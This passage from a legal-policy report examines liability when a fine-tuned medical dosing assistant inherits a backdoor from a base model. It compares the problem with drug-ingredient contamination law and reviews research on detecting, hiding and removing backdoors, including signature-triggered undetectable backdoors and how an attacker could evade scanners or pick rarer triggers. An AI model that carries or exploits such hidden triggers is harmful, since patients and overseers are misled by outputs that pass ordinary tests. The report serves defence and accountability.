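Hacker and Holweg think compute is a useful but crude proxy. In their example, an organisation fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech, which makes it much more dangerous but may take little compute. They would therefore combine a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured look at whether a modification introduces or amplifies a risk. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), they classify system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial modifications, and major fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, and jailbreaking as substantial ones.

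They would treat anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act as a new manufacturer under the directive, so a firm would need to apply only one test to its fine-tuning. But this one-to-one match works only with a test like theirs. Combined with the Commission's one-third threshold, it would leave almost no fine-tuner liable as a modifier.

Their test would probably favour a fine-tuner that changed little and inherited a backdoor. If the backdoor came through intact or weaker, B neither introduced the risk nor amplified it. If B's training activated the backdoor, B did amplify the risk, but a scan before release would be unlikely to reveal this without the trigger. The result in that case depends on whether B is judged by what it could have found or by what its training did. The first approach suits a regulator, who has to tell firms their duties in advance, and the second suits a court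 dealing with an injury that has already happened.

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, objects instead that the law still treats fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model. Zhang argues that fine-tuning reconfigures what a model can do, because it alters the limits of the model's behaviour, its risks and its fitness for a particular job. Zhang would base liability on the ability to control these things. Fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout the process, be separately responsible for their data, and be required to disclose risks and keep records. They would also be responsible for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable.

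This describes B's choice of medical data well, but it is less helpful for a backdoor that was there before B started, because B had no real control over it. If control is the basis of liability, B should bear little responsibility for an unchanged backdoor unless it failed to take reasonable care in looking for one. An activated backdoor fits the idea of reconfiguration better, since B's training did change what the model does. B could still argue that nobody in its position would have foreseen that change. The records Zhang wants fine-tuners to keep would be useful in all these cases, because it is difficult to establish what B's training did without them.

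B would still be liable for the assistant under either proposal. Both proposals concern what a firm did to a model, but a firm that sells a finished product is liable for its components even if it did nothing to them.

### The maker of the finished drug

Drug companies are already in that position. The directive counts raw materials as both products and components, so a company that presses a contaminated ingredient into tablets is liable for the tablets. The directive leaves in place the special compensation systems that some member states have for medicines. Similarly, a judge in the United States held Baxter's heparin defective although someone else had adulterated it.

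If tablet makers had the modifier's exemption, every maker could say that the contamination was in a part its own work had not affected. Patients would then have to pursue the ingredient maker, often in another country and without knowing its name. Accepting B's argument that it barely touched the base model would have the same effect.

The rule's main advantage is that it gives the patient one accountable party who is easy to identify. That party, B, also chose the supplier. B can compare base models, ask what data went into them, and refuse one whose developer will not answer. A firm that knows it will pay for hidden faults in a base model has a reason to check the developer's records as well as the model's performance. It can also buy insurance and include the cost in its price, so the people who benefit from the product help pay for the injuries it causes.

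The case against the rule is that many fine-tuners are small and cannot inspect what they use. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers range from individuals to multinational companies and may know only part of how the underlying model was made. Hugging Face reportedly hosted over 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of others. A drug company can put audit rights in its supply contract and test each batch for a known contaminant. A firm of five people that downloads free weights has no contract with the developer and cannot reliably test for a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know. Making that firm pay may not make anyone safer, and if the award bankrupts it, the patient may get very little.

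Hacker and Holweg would give small firms simpler compliance procedures but would not reduce their liability. The directive does not reduce a small B's liability either. Its one special rule for small software firms lets a component supplier and its customer agree that the customer will not seek to recover compensation from the supplier. If A is the small firm and B has signed such a waiver, B must pay the patient and cannot recover the money from A.

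The finished-product rule has never depended on the seller being able to find the fault, so the objection that fine-tuners cannot inspect the base model is weaker than it seems. Drug makers have not always been able to inspect their ingredients either. Contaminated heparin passed the official tests, and the workshops that supplied the crude material turned Baxter's investigators away. The rule rests on the seller's decision to put the product on the market and its ability to spread the loss better than the patient can.

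Small size is a better objection for hobbyists who share fine-tuned weights, but the directive already excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so the firms it covers are selling something. What a small firm can reasonably do about a fault it cannot see affects whether B was negligent. It should not decide whether a patient injured by B's dosing assistant can recover from B, just as a tablet maker's size does not decide whether its tablets are defective.

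## The duty to test a model obtained from someone else

Under the European directive, B must compensate the patient even if it worked carefully. Its care still matters in the United States, where the patient will probably plead negligence as well, in case the court decides that software is not a product. The negligence claim depends on what a reasonable firm would have done before selling a product built on somebody else's model. The answer is not settled for AI models, but drug law has long had one for firms that buy ingredients.

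### What a drug company must check

A drug maker in the United States may not use any lot of a purchased ingredient until the maker's quality control unit has released it, according to eCFR's *Testing and approval or rejection of components, drug product containers, and closures*. The maker must run at least one test to verify the ingredient's identity, using a test specific to that substance if one exists. It must also check purity, strength and quality. For these it may accept the supplier's report of analysis, but only if it does the specific identity test itself and periodically confirms that the supplier's results are reliable.

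In 2012, four years after the heparin crisis, Congress amended the *Food and Drugs* title of the U.S. Code to say that good manufacturing practice includes "managing the risk of and establishing the safety of raw materials". A drug legally counts as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice. A firm that skips the tests on its raw materials therefore breaks the law even if its pills contain nothing harmful.

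B could copy much of this by treating each release of A's model as a lot, comparing the file's fingerprint with the one A published, and rerunning a sample of the evaluations A reported. These steps would catch a forged copy or an exaggerated claim about the model's abilities, but not a backdoor in the genuine release.

### Diethylene glycol

Drug makers have also relied on identity checks that could not detect a poison. Diethylene glycol is an industrial solvent that damages the kidneys. It is cheap and looks like glycerin, a harmless syrup used in many liquid medicines. In 1937 an American company used it to dissolve an early antibacterial drug, and 107 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires makers to show that a drug is safe before selling it.

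That company had chosen the solvent itself. In most later poisonings, the manufacturer had bought glycerin or a similar ingredient that was already contaminated. FDA's *Testing of Glycerin, Propylene Glycol, Maltitol Solution, Hydrogenated Starch Hydrolysate, Sorbitol Solution* (2023) lists at least 80 deaths in Haiti in 1995 and 1996, hundreds more in four other countries during the 1990s, an outbreak in Panama in 2006, and over 300 deaths, mostly of children under five, in at least seven countries in 2022 and 2023.

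The manufacturers in these cases relied on the supplier's certificate of analysis instead of fully testing the glycerin. Often the certificate was a copy on a distributor's letterhead, so the buyer could not tell who had made the glycerin or how many times traders had resold it. A fine-tuner that downloads a re-uploaded model with a copied description has the same problem.

The American standard for glycerin includes an infrared test and a gas chromatography test. The infrared test identifies glycerin but cannot detect diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. Gas chromatography separates a vaporised sample into its components and can measure diethylene glycol down to the safety limit of 0.10%. A maker that ran only the infrared test could correctly identify the glycerin in a drum and miss the poison mixed into it, just as comparing fingerprints could correctly identify a model and miss a backdoor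 in it.

The FDA found that contamination varied widely from one container to the next, so it recommends testing every container. B's task is easier because all copies of a file are identical, so one good test would cover them all.

The 2023 guidance replaced a narrower one from 2007 and took effect immediately, without the usual public comment, according to Covington's *FDA implements guidance on testing of high risk drug components* (2023). The guidance is not binding, but the testing rules it explains are. FDA warning letters have since cited failures to test starting materials much more often, according to a trade article, *Testing for ethylene glycol, diethylene glycol and methanol*.

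In November 2023 an Indonesian court sentenced the chief executive and three other officials of Afi Farma, which had made contaminated syrup, to two years in prison. Prosecutors said the company had relied on its supplier's certificates instead of testing the ingredient.

A criminal case over the cough syrup Coldrif is still under way in India. Kumar (2026), in the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran, reports that 25 children died and that the High Court of Madhya Pradesh refused bail to the owner of the company that made the syrup. *Coldriff Cough Syrup Deaths* (Pahwa, 2026) reports that the same court granted bail to the proprietor of the firm that supplied the diethylene glycol and to a sales representative. *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (Hindustan Times, 2026) counts 26 deaths and reports that India's Supreme Court refused bail in November 2026 to a paediatrician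 accused of continuing to prescribe the syrup. The accused come from almost every stage of the supply chain, including one who corresponds to clinic C, though bail decisions do not settle guilt.

### Liability without knowledge

The 1938 Act makes it a crime to ship an adulterated drug across state lines, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the shipper knew the drug was adulterated. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them and shipped them under its own label, which is roughly what B does with A's model. The jury could not agree on a verdict for the company but convicted its president, Dotterweich, over two shipments of drugs with misleading labels and one of an adulterated drug.

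The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, though it accepted that this might be hard on someone who had done nothing consciously wrong. It said Congress had preferred to put the hardship on people who at least had "the opportunity of informing themselves" rather than on a helpless public. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that nobody had shown Dotterweich knew of the shipments.

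In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same rule to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 874 stores. FDA inspectors had found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, a year after the agency warned Park about similar conditions in Philadelphia. Park said he had left sanitation to subordinates he trusted. The jury convicted him, and the trial judge fined him $50 on each of five counts. The Supreme Court held that the Act requires "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" but not what is "objectively impossible". A defendant who claims to have been powerless must offer some evidence, and the prosecution must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant was not powerless.

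B's executives could face such a prosecution only if the Act covers their product. It might, because the Act also applies to medical devices, and the FDA treats some software that recommends treatment as a device.

The reasoning behind the two decisions applies well to a backdoor in an altered copy of A's model. If B downloaded such a copy and never compared fingerprints, it had an easy opportunity to inform itself and did not use it. But if the backdoor was in A's genuine release, B can say that finding it was objectively impossible, and a prosecutor might struggle to prove otherwise.

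### The guaranty clause

The Act protects some buyers that trusted their suppliers. Under *21 U.S.C. § 333. Penalties*, a firm that ships an adulterated drug escapes the ordinary criminal penalties if it received the drug in good faith and holds a guaranty, signed by its supplier, that the drug is not adulterated. Giving a false guaranty is itself an offence, which the U.S. Supreme Court considered in *United States v. Walsh* (1947). This protection does not stop an injured patient from suing the buyer.

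eCFR's *General Provisions* suggests a guaranty of a sentence or two, in which the supplier promises that the goods in one shipment, or in that shipment and all later ones, are not adulterated or misbranded. The guaranty no longer applies to goods that become adulterated after delivery.

FDA's *CPG Sec. 110.500 Food and Drug Guaranty* (1980) explains that a distributor cannot rely on a guaranty from a foreign manufacturer alone, because the supplier who gives it must reside in the United States. If the same rule applied to model weights, Moonshot could not have given Cursor a valid guaranty from China, though an American company that supplied the model might have.

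In *Dotterweich*, the Supreme Court left open what happens when a buyer that holds a guaranty makes its own claims on its own label. Most fine-tuners sell under their own names, so lawmakers who copied the guaranty clause into AI law would have to settle that question.

### A guaranty for model weights

No law gives fine-tuners this kind of immunity, but A and B could agree on a guaranty by contract, and a legislature could give it legal effect. The drug version can be short because the Act already defines adulteration and official standards set limits such as 0.10%. A guaranty for weights would have to supply those definitions itself. It might read like this:

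> A guarantees that the file with the fingerprint below is the model it released on the date below, and that the model contains no hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. The model will still contain no such behaviour after further training on clean data by the methods listed below. The attached list of data sources, training stages and safety tests is complete.

A developer would probably want to promise only that it *knows* of no hidden behaviour. That promise is easier to make honestly, but it gives B little protection, because a developer could make it in good faith even if a stranger had poisoned its data. A drug supplier goes further and guarantees that the drug is unadulterated. If A guaranteed its model in the same way, it would be insuring B against a fault that A may be unable to find, and it would charge for that.

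The promise about further training also matters. A drug guaranty can sensibly lapse when the drugs spoil in the buyer's warehouse, whereas a guaranty for weights would be useless to any fine-tuner if it lapsed whenever B changed them. Such a guaranty would also exclude cases in which clean training activates a nearly dormant backdoor. But A cannot promise anything about data it has never seen, so A has to state in the guaranty which kinds of training it covers.

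Few developers that give their weights away would sign such a document. Their refusal would still be useful to B as a warning, because a firm that built a dosing assistant on a model nobody would vouch for would have more trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful. Even a signed guaranty would not be enough to show that B had been careful, since the syrup makers had certificates and relying on them was a large part of what they did wrong.

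### How much care is reasonable

American judges and scholars often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. It is negligent to leave out a precaution if:

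B < P × L

To avoid confusion with company B, this report calls Hand's B, the burden, the cost from here on. If a precaution would prevent only part of the loss, only that part counts.

Across the 500 clinics that use the dosing assistant, the trigger appears in one record a day and the weakened backdoor fires one time in five, causing 73 wrong doses a year. If nobody notices for a year, one wrong dose in ten causes a serious injury, and the average injury costs $500,000, the loss is $3.65 million. The expected loss is $3,650 if one base model in 1,000 has a backdoor like this, or $36,500 if one in 100 does.

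All the figures in the table are invented. The last two columns give the expected loss that each precaution would prevent if B took only that one.

| Precaution | Cost | Share of backdoors stopped | Loss prevented, 1 model in 1,000 backdoored | Loss prevented, 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare fingerprints | $10 | 20% | $730 | $7,300 |
| Scan the weights for triggers | $1,500 | 50% | $1,825 | $18,250 |
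| Retrain to remove unknown backdoors | $10,000 | 90% | $3,285 | $32,850 |
| Audit A's data and training records | $200,000 | 60% | $2,190 | $21,900 |

Comparing fingerprints is clearly worth the cost at both probabilities, and B would be careless not to do it. The scan is barely worth its cost at the lower probability. Retraining is worth it only at the higher one, and the audit isn't worth it at either. Whether B should scan or retrain therefore depends on how common backdoors are in base models, which nobody knows. The first proven case in a widely used model would raise everyone's estimate, and the duty to test would grow with it. Similarly, after the glycerin contamination in Haiti and Panama, no syrup maker could reasonably consider contamination too unlikely to test for.

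The formula also gives an odd result for small firms. If B sold to 50 clinics instead of 500, each figure in the last two columns would fall by 90%, and at the lower probability B would not have to scan. Yet a patient at one of the 50 clinics would face the same risk. Ten such firms could each reasonably decide not to scan a model that one larger firm would have had to scan. A shared scan would solve this, which is relevant to the question of who can test most cheaply.

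Juries usually hear evidence about what a careful firm would do instead of doing this arithmetic. B will probably point out that hardly any firms in its business test for backdoors. That helps B but does not decide the case, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, although most tug owners did not supply them.

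### What a scan can find

A scan's value depends on what it can detect. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for someone in B's position, who has the weights and some clean text but doesn't know the trigger or whether there is one. In tests on 15 language models, the tool found at least 98.3% of the backdoors.

The tool relies on how these backdoors distort a model's internal representation of a sentence, which is a list of numbers that the model computes from the words. In a clean model, adding one odd word hardly changes the list. The researchers measured an average similarity of 0.97 between the lists for sentences with and without the added word, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger reduced the similarity to 0.08. The trigger also made the lists for unrelated sentences more similar, at 0.99 compared with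 0.65 in the clean model.

*Patronus* searches for words that have these effects. It cannot try every combination, so it uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the result, to estimate which replacement word would strengthen the effect most. It swaps that word in and repeats the process. Any word that passes a further check becomes a suspected trigger. The fine-tuner can then block inputs that contain it or retrain the model to ignore it.

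The 98.3% detection rate applies only to backdoors of the kind the researchers planted. The search uses a list of 7,000 words, but a trigger can also be a topic, a writing style or the language of the request. CrowdStrike's results suggest that a mention of Tibet can change a model's behaviour even if nobody planned it. *Patronus* also looks for a distortion that comes from attacks designed to force every triggered sentence to the same internal representation, so an attacker who knows how the scanner works can try a different design.

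False alarms also limit what a scan can prove. Suppose a scanner finds 98.3% of backdoors and wrongly flags 2% of clean models (the 2% is invented for this example). If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a firm that scanned 1,000 models would expect about one correct alarm and 20 false ones. An alarm would give B a reason to investigate, and ignoring it would be unreasonable, but on its own it would be weak evidence that A's model was defective.

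Another approach is to monitor the model while it runs. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of models with deliberately planted backdoors. The classifiers separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, even though their training data didn't include the triggers. The researchers warned that this result might be a by-product of how they had made the backdoors. If the method also works on backdoors planted by someone else, the clinic's assistant could pause for a human check before proposing the wrong dose.

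### Backdoors that no practical test can find

All such tools have a theoretical limit. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model for others can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal.

Their first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The backdoored model gives the attacker's answer when its input contains a valid signature and otherwise behaves like the clean model. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ, and that would take an impractical amount of computing. The attacker can add a signature to almost any input by changing it slightly.

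This protects the backdoor from a tester who can only query the model, but B has the weights and might notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who sees the whole network and all the training data, but the proof covers only certain simple kinds of network. Nobody has proved that an ordinary large language model can hide a backdoor this well.

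The theorem therefore doesn't excuse B from testing, but it does show that no efficient scanner can catch every backdoor in every kind of model. A court should not assume that B was careless just because its tests missed one. The patient has to identify a precaution B could have taken that would probably have worked. The theorem also supports A's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, though A also had the training data.

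### Removing a backdoor without finding it

B might be able to remove a backdoor it cannot find. In August 2026 Huang and colleagues published a study of a two-step method. The defender first trains the model to respond to a new trigger that the defender chooses, then trains it to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor will disappear too.

Across 115 experiments on one model with eight billion parameters, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, while 15% survived fully and 10% survived in part. In the remaining 19%, the old trigger set off the new behaviour instead of the attacker's. No original backdoor survived fully when the old and new triggers were of the same type, such as two place names or two languages. A real defender wouldn't know which type to choose. Using several might improve the odds, but the researchers did not test this.

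The second step removed most of what was left of the original backdoor. When the researchers trained the model to ignore the new trigger and carry on with the user's task, the original backdoor's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, compared with 14 of 18 when they trained it to announce the trigger and refuse. Training it to carry on also lowered its success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points, a modest drop for a model that had completed only 50% to 69% of them before.

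Together that makes 35 of 40 runs, close to the invented 90% in the table. But a backdoor that fires below 5% of the time can still cause harm. If B's customers together have one triggered record a day, a 5% rate causes a wrong dose every 20 days on average.

The method was less reliable when an attacker had planted two to four backdoors in the same model. The first step erased only 28 of 78 backdoors. After the second step, 19 of 21 backdoors were below 5%. Even when the researchers gave the defender one of the attacker's triggers, training the model to ignore it cleared only 52 of the 60 other backdoors.

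These are good results for a method that needs no information about the attack, and they weaken B's argument that nothing could have been done. But they come from one model and one set of tasks, and the researchers had planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. A backdoor that A's model learned during its original training might be harder to remove. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger inside a cleaned model, even though it now behaved normally.

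B also has no way to confirm that the method worked, unlike a drug maker, which can retest an ingredient after filtering it. The researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure the attack success rate before and after. Without the trigger, B would see the same normal behaviour whether the method had removed a backdoor, failed to remove one, or never had one to remove.

### Once the trigger is known

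Chemists had a test for contaminated heparin about two months after the first reports of reactions. From then on, any laboratory could test any supplier's batches, and a firm that sold untested heparin had no excuse.

A backdoor is easy to test for once the trigger is known. Suppose a researcher discloses the phrase that makes A's model propose wrong doses. B can add the phrase to 20 ordinary patient records and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the phrase sets off the backdoor one time in five, B has a 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%, chance of seeing it at least once. The 1,000 ordinary records in B's original trial had about a 1% chance of containing the phrase at all.

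The trigger phrase is much less general than the heparin test, though, which detects the imitation in anybody's heparin. The phrase exposes only one backdoor, in A's model and the products built on it. A different base model could have a different trigger, and A's model could have a second one. The chemists also had clean heparin for comparison, while B may have no version of A's model it can trust to be clean.

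The standard for judging B's care depends on whether the trigger is known. Before anybody knows it, B is like a heparin buyer in 2007, when the official tests could not detect the imitation, and the most a court can fairly expect is a sensible effort with imperfect tools. If B doesn't test for the trigger after it is disclosed, B is like a syrup maker that has a test for diethylene glycol and doesn't run it, and a jury would not need a formula to find that careless.

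### When breaking a safety rule proves negligence

In many American states, breaking a safety law without a good excuse is itself negligence, a doctrine known as negligence per se. The law must aim to prevent the kind of accident that happened, and the victim must belong to the group it protects. The ingredient-testing rule easily meets both conditions when a contaminated syrup harms a patient, because it exists to keep contaminated ingredients from people who take medicines. A patient who sues a syrup maker for breaking the rule therefore doesn't have to prove separately that a careful firm tests its glycerin. Other states treat the breach only as evidence of negligence, especially when the rule is a regulation rather than a statute.

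Only the government can enforce the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act directly, so patients have to sue under state law and use the federal breach as part of their proof. Courts disagree about when patients can do this. In *Bausch v. Stryker Corp.* (2010), a federal appeals court let a woman with a failed hip implant sue over alleged breaches of the FDA's manufacturing rules for medical devices. It rejected the argument that those rules were too general to support a claim.

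The patient must still show that obeying the rule would have prevented the injury. A syrup maker that skipped the chromatography test will usually lose on this point, because the test would have found the poison. A heparin maker that skipped the official tests of 2007 could argue that the contaminated lots would have passed them. B could similarly argue that a scanner it failed to run would have missed the backdoor.

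No American rule currently does this for base models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a framework for managing AI risks, but it is voluntary. A patient could still use it as evidence of what careful firms do. If B's assistant is a medical device, B does have binding duties. Since February 2026 the FDA's manufacturing rules for devices have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard that requires makers to evaluate their suppliers and verify what they buy. A patient could argue that this covers downloaded weights. The standard gives no method for checking weights for a backdoor, so the parties would still have to argue about what was reasonable.

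The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a test. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of pre-trained components, and A's model closely fits the description of a poisoned pre-trained component. But Article 15 doesn't specify a test either, and like the other rules for high-risk systems, it does not apply yet. In Germany, breaking a law meant to protect individuals can make the offender liable for the harm, but no court has yet decided whether Article 15 is such a law.

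A rule for models can work like the glycerin rule only if a judge can tell whether a firm obeyed it. A requirement to "check the model for backdoors" is too vague for that as long as the available tools miss an unknown share of them. But a regulator could already require fine-tuners to compare the file's fingerprint with the developer's and to test for every published trigger for that base model. Both checks cost little and leave a record, so a firm that skipped them would have as little excuse as a syrup maker that never tested its glycerin.

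## Proving which party's work caused the harm

European law lets the patient recover damages from B without showing where the backdoor came from, because B is liable for every component of the assistant it sells. The origin matters if B is bankrupt and the patient turns to A, or if B pays and wants the money back from A. A court then has to determine whether the fault was already in A's release, was introduced by B's training, or required both.

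### Comparing the base with the modified model

Under Hacker and Holweg's proposed comparison, the fine-tuner alone is liable if the unmodified base model doesn't produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate. If both firms contributed, for example because the fine-tuner worsened an existing risk, both may be liable, and the patient could then collect the full amount from either.

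Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned model works for faults that ordinary questions will reveal. One example is a chatbot that assesses eligibility for car insurance and treats some groups of customers unfairly. If the base model is unfair to the same groups, the problem came from the base model. If only the fine-tuned model is unfair to them, the fine-tuning data is the likely source.

Comparing the base model with the fine-tuned model doesn't show where a backdoor came from if the tests omit the trigger, because a backdoored base model looks clean without it. Running more random tests is not a practical way to find the trigger.

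In the clinic example, the trigger phrase appears in one patient record in 100,000. It would be rarer in general text, so suppose it appears in one input in 10 million. If p is that frequency and n is the number of random tests, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the trigger |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 10% |
| 10 million | 63% |
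| 30 million | 95% |

Running 30 million tests at one per second would take almost a year. If the backdoor fires on only one in five inputs that contain the trigger, it would take about 150 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it fire.

Seeing it fire may not be enough either, because a wrong dose looks like an ordinary mistake. Suppose A's model gets one dose in 1,000 wrong for ordinary reasons. In 30 million tests it would make about 30,000 such mistakes, and chance alone could easily move that total by 170 either way. The backdoor would add about three. The extra errors would stand out only after roughly 400 billion tests. (A backdoor that sends out a password file is easier to notice, since a clean model practically never does that.)

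A's model can therefore pass without any cheating. If A planted the backdoor, it could make the evidence against B look stronger just by choosing a rarer trigger.

### Testing with the trigger

After an injury, the best place to look for the trigger is the patient's record, because something in it set off the backdoor. Suppose the clinic kept the exact text, which is 2,000 words long. Testers can paste each half into an ordinary record for which they know the right dose, and run each version 20 times. Twenty runs will almost always expose a backdoor that fires one time in five. The testers then split whichever half produced a wrong dose and repeat. Narrowing 2,000 words to one takes up to eleven rounds, or about 440 runs. The search can fail if the trigger is a writing style, or two phrases that work only together, because cutting up the text would destroy the trigger.

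Once the testers have the trigger, they can run records containing it through three models: A's release, B's assistant, and a clean base model given the same fine-tuning as B's assistant. They also run the same records without the trigger to measure how often each model is wrong anyway.

| A's release | B's assistant | Clean model with B's fine-tuning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong doses | Wrong doses | Normal | B inherited the backdoor from A |
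| Normal | Wrong doses | Wrong doses | B's data or training created it |
| Almost normal | Wrong doses | Normal | A's release and B's training both contributed |
| Wrong doses | Wrong doses | Wrong doses | Both sources have the fault, or the phrase confuses any model |
| Wrong doses | Normal | Normal | B's training removed the backdoor, and the wrong dose had another cause |

When all three models give wrong doses, the testers can try the phrase on the clean model as it was before any fine-tuning. If that model also fails, the phrase itself is confusing, and the errors could happen without anyone planting a backdoor.

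The clean model matters most when B's training has activated a nearly dormant backdoor. In the advertising experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, a court that saw only the compromised model before and after fine-tuning might have blamed the fine-tuning alone. Comparison with clean models given the same fine-tuning showed that the base model was also at fault.

The result can also depend on the number of tests. Suppose a backdoor fires on 3.8% of triggered inputs in A's release and never in a clean model. In 100 tests of each model, A's would misbehave about four times, too few for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In 1,000 tests of each, it would misbehave about 38 times, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A has a reason to prefer the smaller test, so before accepting that there was no effect, a court should ask how small an effect the test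 could have detected.

A clean model for the comparison may be hard to find. If someone uploaded an altered copy to the hub, the testers can use A's genuine release. But if the planted material was in A's training data, a clean version of the same model may not exist, and making one could cost as much as the original training. The testers might instead use a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) from before the model saw the planted text, or another developer's model of similar size. In either case, A can object that a different model may react differently to B's data.

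Repeating B's fine-tuning doesn't give exactly the same result each time either, partly because training usually presents the examples in random order. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor was almost twice as strong in one run as in another, so a single rerun is weak evidence. Several reruns of a light fine-tune should still be affordable in a lawsuit over a serious injury.

### Records and reference copies

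These tests need A's original weights, the version of B's assistant the clinic was using on the day of the harm, B's training data and settings, and the clinic's log of inputs and outputs. Finding out how the backdoor got into the base model also requires A's training records. No one party has all of this evidence, and some parties would benefit if part of it were lost.

A's open weights are the hardest evidence to lose, because many people hold copies and can check them against a published fingerprint. B's versions are easier to lose, since a firm that updates its assistant every month may overwrite the one that injured the patient. Keeping old versions is inexpensive. Even a model the size of Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, takes up roughly a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Hacker and Holweg advise firms to keep an inventory of their AI models and an audit trail, partly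 so that they can defend themselves later.

Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers would deposit reference copies of their unmodified models. The database that the EU AI Act already requires covers only high-risk systems and holds descriptions, not the models themselves. They think depositing weights is practical but depositing training data is not, because of its size and sensitivity. They also propose a separate voluntary register to record the main features of modified models.

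If a developer deposited nothing, courts would presume that its base model was defective and, in a negligence claim, that the developer was at fault. The developer could rebut this by showing that the base model does not produce the harmful output, either with documents or by giving evidence to a neutral third party under a confidentiality agreement. Legislators would have to create the presumption, since Hacker and Holweg doubt that courts would derive one from a voluntary scheme.

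For open weights, the repository would mainly add a reliable date and an undisputed copy. It would be more valuable for models that customers can only use on the developer's servers, because the developer can replace such a model and leave nobody with the old one. Its weakness in backdoor cases is that A could run its base model without the trigger and offer the clean result as a rebuttal. A law that adopted the idea should require A to run the model on the input that led to the injury. It could also require A to deposit fingerprints of its training data and checkpoints. The fingerprints would take almost no space and reveal nothing useful about the contents, but would let a court check years later that the records A produces are the ones it had at release.

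### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

Articles 9 and 10 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive deal with the patient's lack of evidence. Under Article 9, a patient whose facts and evidence make the claim plausible can ask the court to order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The defendant can also ask for evidence from the patient.

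According to the preamble to the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it has. A court could therefore order B to list every version of the assistant and the data used to build each. It is less clear whether the court could order B to retrain a clean model for comparison, because that would be an experiment, which goes well beyond compiling existing evidence.

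Article 9 covers only evidence that a defendant has. If the patient sues only B, B can truthfully say that it has never seen A's training data. Article 9 also doesn't cover the clinic's logs unless the patient has sued the clinic. The preamble leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who suspects the base model therefore has a reason to sue A from the start. In the United States, parties can usually demand documents from people outside the lawsuit, but they may be unable to get them from a company abroad. Zhejiang Huahai withheld documents even though it was a defendant, and its president failed to appear for questioning.

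Under Article 10, the patient must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The court presumes the defect if the defendant fails to disclose required evidence, if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Proposing a hundred times the right dose might also be an obvious malfunction for an assistant, but proposing 20% too much probably would not be.

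Missing logs can also help the patient. The preamble says that a product without a legally required means of logging counts as breaking a safety rule. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically. Once that requirement applies, a high-risk assistant built without logging could be presumed defective.

If the patient has established a defect, and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. A drug overdose is the kind of damage one would expect from a backdoor that alters doses.

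The last presumption covers cases that are too technical to prove in the usual way. It applies if the patient still has excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure, but shows that it is likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty and says that a claimant need not explain how an AI system works. Hacker and Holweg call the presumption a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof. The preamble describes it as a way to avoid a reversal, which seems closer to the text because the patient still has to show that the defect or link is likely.

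A defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. B might give the patient's record to the assistant again and show that it now proposes the right dose. But if the backdoor activates one time in five, the assistant will still propose the right dose in 80% of single reruns, and it will do so five times in a row about a third of the time, so a court should ask for many more than five reruns.

None of the presumptions settles which firm created the fault. The patient doesn't need to know this to claim against B. To claim against A, the patient must establish that A's model was defective, and the presumption for technical cases may help. A can then escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, so A loses if the evidence on that point is evenly balanced. A could get that proof by comparing how all three models respond to the trigger, but good benchmark scores should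 not be enough.

These rules apply only to claims under the directive. A patient who has to sue in negligence under national law will usually need to prove fault without them. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it.

### When several models could be the source

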